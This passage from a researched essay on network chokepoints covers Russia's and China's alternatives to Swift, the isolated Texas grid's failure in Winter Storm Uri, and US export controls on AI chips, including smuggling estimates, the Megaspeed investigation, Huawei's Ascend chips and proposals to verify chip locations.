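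Mergers and closures among Russian banks may account for some of the decline in membership of SPFS, Russia's messaging network, but the lack of foreign members is harder to explain that way. In June 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using SPFS. That November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that it would treat joining as a "red flag" and might take aggressive action against those that did. Foreign banks now have little reason to join. SPFS also carries only messages, so it cannot replace the dollar and euro accounts that Russian banks have lost.

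### China's payment system

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages, whereas Swift only carries messages. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reports in *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026) that at the end of August 2026 CIPS had 211 direct participants, which hold accounts in the system, and 1,642 indirect ones, which pay through a direct participant. It also reports that about 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions make payments through CIPS. That is nearly half as many institutions as Swift connects.

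CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg calculation reported by the Chinese news site ifeng in *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). That is about $137 billion a day over roughly 200 working days. The dollar network CHIPS averaged $2.014 trillion a day in 2025 (Payments Dive, 2026), about 15 times as much. The CHIPS figure includes some domestic payments but excludes all dollars that move through the Federal Reserve.

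CIPS still relies partly on Swift, because indirect participants have to send instructions to their direct participants, and a Swift message is often the easiest way. But more yuan payments now seem to bypass Swift. The yuan's share of payments on Swift fell from a peak of 4.7% in July 2024 to 2.75% in May 2026, according to monthly figures in Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026), while CIPS was setting records. ifeng reports that the Peterson Institute, an American research body, sees this as evidence that payments are moving off Swift.

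China's central bank governor puts the yuan's share of global payments at 6% to 7% when CIPS and transfers inside banks are counted, compared with 3% to 4% in Swift's data (Ding, 2026, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*). If the two measures are comparable, roughly half of yuan payments do not appear in Swift's data. However, the governor has an interest in a high figure, and transfers within a single bank are not evidence of a rival network.

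### Digital currencies

Central banks have also tried to bypass correspondent banks. On a platform called mBridge, banks in China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates could pay one another directly in digital money issued by their central banks. The Bank for International Settlements, which helped to develop mBridge, withdrew in 2024. China has since opened its own platform for sending digital yuan abroad. Twenty-six banks joined it in June 2026, including some that operate in Brazil, Qatar and Thailand (Li, 2026, *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform*).

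The total value of digital yuan payments is a poor measure of the currency's use in foreign trade. Payments had reached 14.2 trillion yuan by September 2025, nearly double the figure 14 months earlier, according to Ledger Insights' *China's digital yuan CBDC processes $2 trillion. mBridge scale revealed*. But the average payment was 428 yuan, or about $60, which suggests people were using it for shopping.

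### Does using a chokepoint wear it out?

Farrell and Newman predicted that the more a state exploits its hold over a network, the more others will do to escape. They argue that states stay in a network only while its benefits exceed its costs, including the risk of exclusion. Suppose a country would lose $50 billion a year if it were cut off. If its government puts the chance at 1% a year, the expected loss is $500 million a year, and a substitute network costing $2 billion a year is not worth building. If the government sees a large country cut off and raises its estimate to 5%, the expected loss rises to $2.5 billion a year and the substitute is worth building. Each use of the chokepoint therefore increases the burden (B) on countries that nobody has punished yet.

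The SPFS fits this prediction, since Russia built it after a threat. China's trade also gives the prediction some support. According to ifeng's summary of a May 2026 Goldman Sachs report, the share of China's goods trade settled in yuan had risen from 13% in 2019 to 30%. The People's Bank of China's *人民币国际化报告（2025）* (2025) implies a share of 24.8% in 2023 and gives 27.2% for 2024, so most of the rise came in the first four years.

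That growth had other causes as well. China has long wanted its companies to avoid exchange-rate risk, and Goldman Sachs finds that buying bonds is now the largest use of cross-border yuan, at 46%. Investors who buy Chinese bonds for the return are not escaping sanctions, but their purchases add traffic to CIPS and so make it more useful to those who are.

The dollar's role in international payments has not shrunk much. Its share of payments by value on Swift rose from about 40% in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine, to 50.73% in May 2026. Some of the increase may be an artefact, because Swift warns that its shares shift when banks change the types of message they send. Yuan payments moving off Swift would also raise the dollar's share, but the yuan's share has fallen only about two percentage points from its peak. In trade finance, which covers instruments such as letters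 of credit, the dollar had 82.5% and the yuan 7.0%. *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar* (Hoffman, 2026) cites Atlantic Council data showing that the dollar still dominates trade and currency dealing, though the yuan is gaining.

US sanctions can disrupt payments even between countries that have their own payment networks, because their banks also do business in dollars. In December 2023 the US government threatened to punish foreign banks that financed Russia's military suppliers, and several Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia. China had not joined the sanctions and had its own settlement system, but the banks' dollar business was worth more to them than their Russian customers. Russian importers waited weeks for payments to clear or paid intermediaries to get them through.

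Even America's allies found it hard to leave. Farrell and Newman, following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, thought the system was most likely to change if allies defected, because allies control hubs or could build their own. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without sending money through American-linked banks. Few European companies would risk their American business for the Iranian market, so INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners wound it up in 2023.

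The evidence suggests that control over payment messaging loses its power much faster than control over the dollar. A large country can build its own messaging system within a few years, and exclusion from Swift gives it a strong reason to. But its trading partners still want dollars, and the United States can punish them for helping. Even a small substitute deprives the United States of information, because payments made outside Swift don't appear in the records that the Treasury has searched since 2001.

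Anyone replacing Swift or the dollar has to persuade other countries to switch. China's efforts to make its own AI chips don't require this, but they do depend on engineering and on having enough domestic buyers to spread the cost.

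## 2021: Winter Storm Uri and the cost of an isolated grid

By staying off the interstate grids, the Texas power companies gave up the ability to draw heavily on their neighbours in an emergency. This lost backup is V in the opt-out condition, and for decades it looked small. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri brought the Texas grid within minutes of collapse.

### The night of 15 February

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), is the fullest account. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable on ERCOT's grid from the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of 17 February. That was nearly half of the grid's record winter demand of 69,871 megawatts, set on the evening of 14 February.

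When customers draw more power than the plants supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 cycles a second. If it stays below 59.4 for nine minutes, protective switches disconnect many Texas plants. The frequency fell below that level at 1:51 a.m. Operators had already told utilities to cut off some customers, and they now ordered much larger cuts, which reached 10,500 megawatts by 2 a.m. The frequency was back above 59.4 after four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed low for another four minutes and 37 seconds, about 17,000 megawatts of additional generation would have shut down, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

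Isolation made the night more dangerous. A small grid's frequency falls faster than a large one's when a plant fails, and every plant that could respond automatically was inside Texas. A total blackout would also have been hard to reverse. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, and ERCOT could not count on its neighbours for it. ERCOT had 28 units, including backups, designed to start without outside power, but 82% of them broke down, lost output or failed to start at some point during the storm.

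The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts on the evening of 15 February and lasted nearly three days. Utilities had planned to rotate them among neighbourhoods, but they had to spare hospitals and other critical users and reserve circuits carrying a quarter of demand for automatic disconnection, which left too few circuits to rotate. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

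### Deaths and damage

The Texas health department's final count was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 people died of cold exposure, 25 of existing illnesses that the storm made worse, 22 on icy roads, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, 10 in fires and nine from falls and other injuries. According to The Texas Tribune (2022), the department classed 148 of the deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible.

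The true death toll is probably much higher. In May 2021, when the official count stood at 151, BuzzFeed News compared deaths in the worst week with the number expected from earlier trends. Leaving out deaths from Covid-19, it estimated that the storm had killed 702 people that week, with a range of 426 to 978. Even the low end is 1.7 times the final official count. Much of the difference seems to be deaths among people with heart disease or diabetes, whose death certificates often did not mention the cold. Only about a dozen of the state's 254 counties have their own medical examiner.

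An excess-death estimate cannot show which people died because of the storm, or separate the effects of the cold from those of the power cuts. But neighbouring states that went through the same storm without long power cuts had no similar spike in deaths, so the cuts probably caused most of the excess.

Estimates of the damage range from $80 billion to $200 billion. FERC and NERC cite the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which put the direct and indirect losses from the outages at $80 billion to $130 billion. The San Antonio Current gives $195 billion for the whole storm, which may include damage the cold would have done even with the power on.

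### What the ties could carry

ERCOT had four ties to other grids, two to the Southwest Power Pool and two to Mexico. Together they could import at most 1,220 megawatts, or 6% of the 20,000 megawatts that ERCOT cut. *Transmission Makes the Power System Resilient to Extreme Weather* (2021), which Michael Goggin wrote for ACORE, a renewable-energy trade body, puts actual imports at about 800 megawatts. Mexico lost its own gas supply and stopped exporting early on 15 February, and the Southwest Power Pool interrupted its exports at times. Keeping every tie full would have added about 420 megawatts, or 2% of what ERCOT cut.

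The neighbouring grids were short of power too. The Southwest Power Pool, which serves most of the Texas Panhandle, cut up to 2,718 megawatts for a total of four hours and 20 minutes over two days. MISO, which runs the grid in 15 states from Minnesota to the eastern edge of Texas, cut 700 megawatts in its southern region for two hours and 41 minutes because it was short of power. At other times it cut a combined 2,000 megawatts because its lines were overloaded.

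MISO's southern region lost nearly as much of its supply as Texas did. Over two days its missing generation averaged 14,500 megawatts, or 45% of its record winter demand, compared with 49% in Texas. The main difference was imports. At the peak, MISO imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east, where the weather was milder, and passed some of it on to the Southwest Power Pool. The Southwest Power Pool cut off customers twice, both times just after losing part of those imports.

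El Paso, which is on the western grid, had only brief outages, but its utility had also prepared its plants for cold after a freeze in 2011. The Panhandle and the eastern edge of Texas are better evidence for the value of interconnection, because many plants on their grids froze and the ordered power cuts still lasted hours instead of days.

### How much larger ties would have helped

*An Open-source Extendable Model and Corrective Measure Assessment* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) replayed the blackout on a simplified model of the Texas grid. In the model, customers went without 930 gigawatt-hours, close to the 999 estimated from ERCOT's data. (A gigawatt-hour is one gigawatt of power for an hour.) Each extra gigawatt of ties reduced the shortfall by 64 gigawatt-hours, or about 7%. At that rate, a 3-gigawatt (3,000-megawatt) line would have prevented about a fifth of the shortfall. The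 model's new lines brought power from California and Florida, so the result assumes that distant states had power to spare.

Preparing plants for cold helped far more in the same model. Winterising 60% of generating capacity reduced the shortfall to 41 gigawatt-hours, and winterising about 80% prevented the blackout. These simulations included some shortage of gas.

ACORE estimates that each extra gigawatt of ties to the south-eastern states would have saved $993 million during Uri, while long-distance lines cost about $700 million a gigawatt on average. It concludes that one storm could have paid for the line. But FERC and NERC found that the closest match to Uri was in December 1983, 37 years earlier. Repaying $700 million over 40 years at 7% interest costs about $52 million a year. Saving $993 million once every 37 years averages about $27 million a year, or about half of that. ACORE values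 the same gigawatt at $75 million in the Texas heat wave of August 2019, so a similar heat wave every three years would roughly cover the rest, before counting any ordinary trade.

At ACORE's prices, that makes a new tie a reasonable investment but not an obvious bargain. ACORE, whose members would gain from more power lines, acknowledges that each new line reduces the value of the next. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the deaths from the storm.

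In 2023 Congress told NERC to work out how much more power the country's regions should be able to exchange. NERC's *Interregional Transfer Capability Study* (2024) applied the weather of past years to the grid expected in 2033. According to *NERC Interregional Transfer Capability Study Summary for ERCOT Supply Analysis Working Group* (Henry, 2024), ERCOT would run short in ten weather events, by as much as 18,926 megawatts. NERC recommended 14,100 megawatts of new ties to Colorado, the Southwest Power Pool and MISO, 40% of its national total. Some shortages would remain even with those ties. NERC did not consider cost or how likely the weather was. At ACORE's average price, the Texas ties would cost about $10 billion.

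### The case for staying separate

Defenders of the Texas grid reply that failures of plants and gas supply caused the blackout, and the federal inquiry largely supports them. Freezing equipment caused 44% of generator failures across Texas and the neighbouring grids, and 81% of those freezing failures happened at temperatures within the plants' own design limits. Fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused another 31%. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half, and the power cuts reduced it further by shutting down gas wells and processing plants that nobody had listed as critical.

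Despite federal regulation, plants in the neighbouring markets were not much better prepared for winter than those in Texas. FERC and NERC found that 7% of ERCOT's generating units had no winter plan, compared with 15% in the Southwest Power Pool. Both agencies had urged owners to winterise after the 2011 freeze, but no federal standard required it anywhere. Isolation therefore explains why Texas could not import enough power to cover its shortfall, as MISO mostly did, but not why the plants froze.

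Ties to other grids are not always reliable either. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility with many interstate connections, had to cut off customers, while Texas got through without ordered power cuts. A tie between them would mainly have helped Tennessee that week.

ERCOT told federal regulators in February 2025 that building more generation was "a better approach" than building ties to other grids, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT can connect a new plant in about 30 months, whereas a large line between regions can take more than a decade. Texas also offers low-interest loans to companies that build gas plants. Speed is an advantage, but new gas plants rely on the same wells and pipelines that froze in 2021, while a line to Mississippi would reach plants under different weather.

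The power company NRG (2025) argues that ties to other grids would make Texas less reliable. Texas pays plants for the electricity they sell but, unlike some markets, not for being available. NRG argues that imports would lower the high prices plants depend on during shortages, so owners would close some plants and build fewer. It adds that the imports might not arrive when Texas needed them. The argument is plausible, but NRG sells power in Texas and would lose money if it had to compete with imports.

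Another claimed benefit is that a single state can build power lines quickly. In 2008 the Texas commission approved lines to carry wind power from West Texas and the Panhandle to the cities, and spread the cost over all the grid's customers. Companies finished about 3,600 miles by early 2014. Texas did not need other states to agree or a federal regulator to decide who would pay. The commission can still act quickly. In August 2026 it unanimously approved more than 400 miles of new lines, mainly for the oil and gas industry, although the state Senate and some House members had asked it to wait (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

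By the time of the storm, wind made up about a quarter of ERCOT's generating capacity. It made up 29% in the Southwest Power Pool, which operates in 14 states under federal regulation. So isolation may have made the Texas lines easier to build, but a grid could add a lot of wind power without it.

### What has changed since

In June 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which requires power plants to prepare for extreme weather and lets the state inspect them. It imposes similar duties on gas facilities, but only those that directly serve power plants and that the state has mapped as part of the electricity supply. A federal standard that took effect in April 2023 requires a cold-weather plan for generating units, including those in Texas. Gas remains a problem, though. After Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, Goggin told a House subcommittee that gas had accounted for most generator outages in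 every recent extreme winter storm (*Written Testimony of Michael Goggin*, 2026).

The largest proposed tie is Southern Spirit, a line to Mississippi first called Southern Cross. Pattern Energy's *Southern Spirit Transmission* (2025) describes a privately funded direct-current line about 320 miles long that could carry about 3,000 megawatts in either direction, more than doubling the capacity of the existing ties. The project obtained its federal order in 2014 and approval from Texas about two years later, according to S&P Global. Louisiana approved it in August 2024, and by October Pattern had about half the land it needed, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The company had applied to Mississippi in 2017 and amended the application in 2023.

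ATXtoday puts the line's cost at $2.6 billion, with construction due to start in 2026 and service in late 2029. Texas will therefore have at least three more winters with roughly the import capacity it had during Uri. ERCOT and the state commission are still concerned about triggering federal jurisdiction, and RTO Insider's *ERCOT, PUC Adamant* reports that both have publicly denied the line would do so.

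Legislation to force a connection has not passed. In February 2024 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Austin, introduced the Connect the Grid Act, which would have required large links between the Texas grid and its neighbours. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Who paid

The opt-out condition treats V as a loss to the firm that leaves, but in Texas most of the loss was E, the harm to other people. Utilities lost a few days' sales, while more than two-thirds of Texans lost power, for 42 hours on average, according to a University of Houston study cited by BuzzFeed News. The executives opened the switches in 1935 to avoid rate reviews and federal control over their securities, and they had little reason to consider how a winter outage might harm Texans 85 years later.

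Any savings on bills from isolation were small for each customer, but the losses were concentrated among people who were old, ill or poorly housed. Of the 161 people who died of cold exposure, 125 were 60 or older. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* covers 1,174 Texas nursing homes, 231 of which lost power or water. Losing either was associated with a death rate 0.13 percentage points higher. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* found that the outages, burst pipes and lack of food affected some Houston-area communities more than others.

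Many Texans can choose their electricity company, but none can choose their grid. Houston is on ERCOT's grid, and Beaumont, about 85 miles east, is on MISO's. That week the ordered power cuts lasted hours in MISO's southern region and nearly three days in ERCOT's.

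## 2022–2026: chip export controls, smuggling and home-made chips

A Texas power company could leave the interstate grid by opening a switch, and a bank could leave the Federal Reserve by changing its charter. It is much harder for a developer to train a large AI model without American-designed chips, because hardly anyone else makes comparable ones. Advanced chips are probably the strongest chokepoint in AI, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to slow China's progress. Some Chinese buyers have evaded the controls through diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them. Others have switched to chips from Chinese companies.

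### Why advanced chips are hard to replace

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, TSMC their manufacturing, and ASML the lithography machines used to make them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data very quickly. Manufacturers package HBM with AI processors because a processor can spend much of its time waiting for data. A country that wants its own AI chips has to replace all of these suppliers, and the weakest replacement limits how many chips it can finish.

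Most of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, but the United States can restrict their sales through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American export law covers a foreign-made item if it was made using certain American technology or software, or if the factory depends on equipment made with such technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines to deposit, etch or inspect layers of material, and almost every chip designer uses American software. In 2020 the US government applied the rule to Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and electronics company, and TSMC stopped shipping chips to it that September.

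As with the Texas power companies, one connection is enough to trigger the rule. A single essential American machine can bring a chip factory's output under American export law. To escape the law, the factory would have to replace every American machine and program it depends on. China has been trying to do this for years.

The rule also depends on foreign companies having something to lose if they break it. TSMC obeys because it needs American equipment and customers. The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to sell China its most advanced machines, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some older equipment.

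### Four years of changing limits

The October 2022 controls covered advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. A chip needed a licence only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. The company made the A800 for China and limited its data exchange to 400 gigabytes a second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the processors in the A800 and H800 as "basically identical" to those in the A100 and H100.

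In October 2023 the US government dropped the condition about data exchange and added a limit on performance per square millimetre, which made it harder to avoid the controls by splitting a processor into smaller ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, just below the nearest limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the US government required a licence for them in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which counts these chips as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that this measure ignores memory and software. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it reads data from its memory faster.

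In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world. Its January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, let 18 allies buy freely and kept the restrictions on China and Russia. About 120 other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, could each import up to 790 million TPP of chips from 2025 to 2027 without special authorisation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Approved companies could build larger data centres in these countries if they met security conditions.

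A cap would have made it harder to buy chips in one country for resale in another. But it also burdened countries that had broken no rules and gave them a reason to look for another supplier. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration said the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

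In July 2025 the US government said it would allow H20 sales to China again, but China then restricted imports of the chip. That December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The January 2026 rule put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order. It also can ship at most half as many of any chip model to China and Macau as it has shipped for use in the United States.

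An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every batch. The exporter must require the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers, and must list any remote users in China and seven other places. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

The case-by-case policy does not cover Chinese companies' sites in other countries, where BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence. A Chinese company can therefore find it easier to get permission for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

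### How many chips have reached China?

Researchers have to estimate chip smuggling from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips totalled 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI compute in China and about 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It first listed allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the H100-equivalents. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up by assuming that about a quarter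 of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The result depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. If the listed chips that really reached China are equivalent to 130,000 H100s, the implied total is 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's median estimate by this method is 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

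The other approach starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters found dozens of sellers there. For 2024, Epoch AI multiplied a range of 38 to 150 sellers by a range of 204 to 12,000 chips sold per seller. It added an allowance for buyers who did not use these sellers and reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance, because their ranges are wide enough to overlap under many assumptions. Other published estimates are not independent checks either. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI borrowed much of its market method from that work, and a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also started from it.

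Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is large and is consistent with the indictments.

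The courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million worth of servers were diverted. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues point out in *5G CATS* (2026) that investigators in such cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the chips may have trained several models. Yang reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) that some buyers were universities the US government had already blacklisted.

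### Megaspeed

Megaspeed runs data centres and rents out the Nvidia chips in them. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 processors. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June federal agents visited the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

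The government confirmed all this only on 16 November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). By then, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after acknowledging an affair, reportedly with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the espionage claims. Megaspeed says the executive left in August 2025, and it has pledged to cooperate with investigators, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). The two departments said they would pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges.

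In November 2025, Megaspeed brought about $787 million of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia, at least 17,544 of them, according to customs records reported in a Bloomberg investigation that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia says it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that June, and the US government gives the same date. Yet in November Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and the government had said no. Server makers buy Nvidia's chips and resell them in finished machines, which could explain how chips arrived after Nvidia's own sales stopped.

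Nvidia's inspectors counted Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but gave no number. It had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed equipment. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a figure 50,000 too low for the chips its partners sold to Megaspeed. This may be the same discrepancy the inspectors found.

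This evidence does not prove that any Megaspeed chips reached China. The records show imports into Malaysia, and a chip missing from one data centre could be in a warehouse or another country. Epoch AI therefore allows for the possibility that none did. Leaving out Megaspeed would cut Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions by 39%.

The case shows how slowly enforcement can move, even when a company is under investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, and the US government responded to the scandal with tougher export measures that month.

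### China's own chips

Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Its Ascend 910C performs about 80% as many 16-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. Huawei announced that its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, would perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the H100's rate and a fifth of the rate of Nvidia's B200, whose sales rose sharply in 2025.

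Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910Cs performs about 1.7 times as many operations as Nvidia's system of 72 GB200 processors, but uses 3.9 times as much power. The extra power is part of K, the cost of the substitute. China has plenty of electricity, so it can supply that power more easily than most countries. But it also has to make about five times as many chips.

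Huawei's bigger problem is output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. By comparison, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, but that the company admits supply cannot keep up.

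Memory seems to be the tightest bottleneck. No Chinese manufacturer was producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume as of late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships chips with its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer. The US government restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already built up stocks.

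The processors are also hard to make because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, lacks ASML's most advanced machines. It has to print each fine layer in several passes on older ones, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Part of Huawei's earlier supply came from TSMC, despite the ban. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors that ended up with Huawei.

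Chinese developers rarely publish which chips they used, so it is hard to say how many leading models were trained on domestic chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while using Huawei chips to run the finished model.

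Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend processors. In January 2026 the developer Zhipu said it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. So large training runs on Chinese chips are possible. But Huawei has a commercial interest in promoting its chips, and an image generator is a less demanding test than a leading general-purpose model. Changing chips also means rewriting software built for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and losing some of the tools that came with it, a loss that counts as part of V.

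### Checking where a chip is

Export controls apply when a company ships a chip. Ansari observes that they rely on governments being able to check afterwards who is using the chip and whether it has moved to another country, but provide no way to do so. Several researchers have proposed that the chip's hardware should help with these checks.

A location check uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message and its reply take at least one millisecond for every 100 kilometres between sender and receiver. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key installed at the factory and sends back. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres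 from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a nearby chip may have a slow connection.

Engineers have demonstrated location verification on H100s with ordinary rented cloud servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested rented chips without the manufacturer's help. Measurements from 168 points placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of the data centre its provider had named, and ruled out all 11 false locations. They placed an older V100 only within 270 kilometres, because the nearest reliable measuring point was farther away. A similar test with just 30 points could not rule out Reykjavik as the location of a machine in Sofia.

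Alpay and Alpay also identified each chip by tiny differences in how long its parts take to reach memory. The pattern stayed almost unchanged through six hours of heavy use. But they compared the identities of only two chips, which were different models, and the providers were not trying to deceive them.

An owner who wants to hide a chip may try to make its replies appear to come from an approved place. Each extra millisecond of delay the checker tolerates allows the chip to be about 100 kilometres farther away. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package and putting a dedicated cell at each approved site. In simulation, genuine replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, which leaves about 260 kilometres of uncertainty, compared with nearly 4,000 on ordinary 5G.

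Under their design, each successful check would also give the chip a lease, or short-lived permission to compute. If the lease ran out, the chip would pause until it passed another check. A compliant chip would miss about one check in 1,000, so the checker would flag a chip only after nine misses in its last 1,000 checks, which would happen to a compliant chip about once in a million such periods. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated one chip per cell and have not built the hardware. The design would not work on chips already in use, because the radio has to be inside the package.

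Checking chips' locations over the internet would be cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates the cost at less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The checks work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. Investigators have found that chips are typically diverted in transit, so the checks would mainly reveal that a chip had not appeared where it should. That is still useful if someone keeps a register of where every chip should be.

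Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to deliver particular chips, chosen at random, to an American embassy or consulate within a day or two. If an owner had diverted 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, thirty random requests would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. Inspectors can also visit data centres, but visits are expensive and do not always work. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors during a visit.

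### The Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder reports that it is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. A customer who intended to divert chips could choose not to install it.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year, rather than the original 180 days, to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. Location checks and periodic inspections would both count as mechanisms. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that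 inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because owners can prepare for a scheduled visit. The bill lets the department decide whether to require this.

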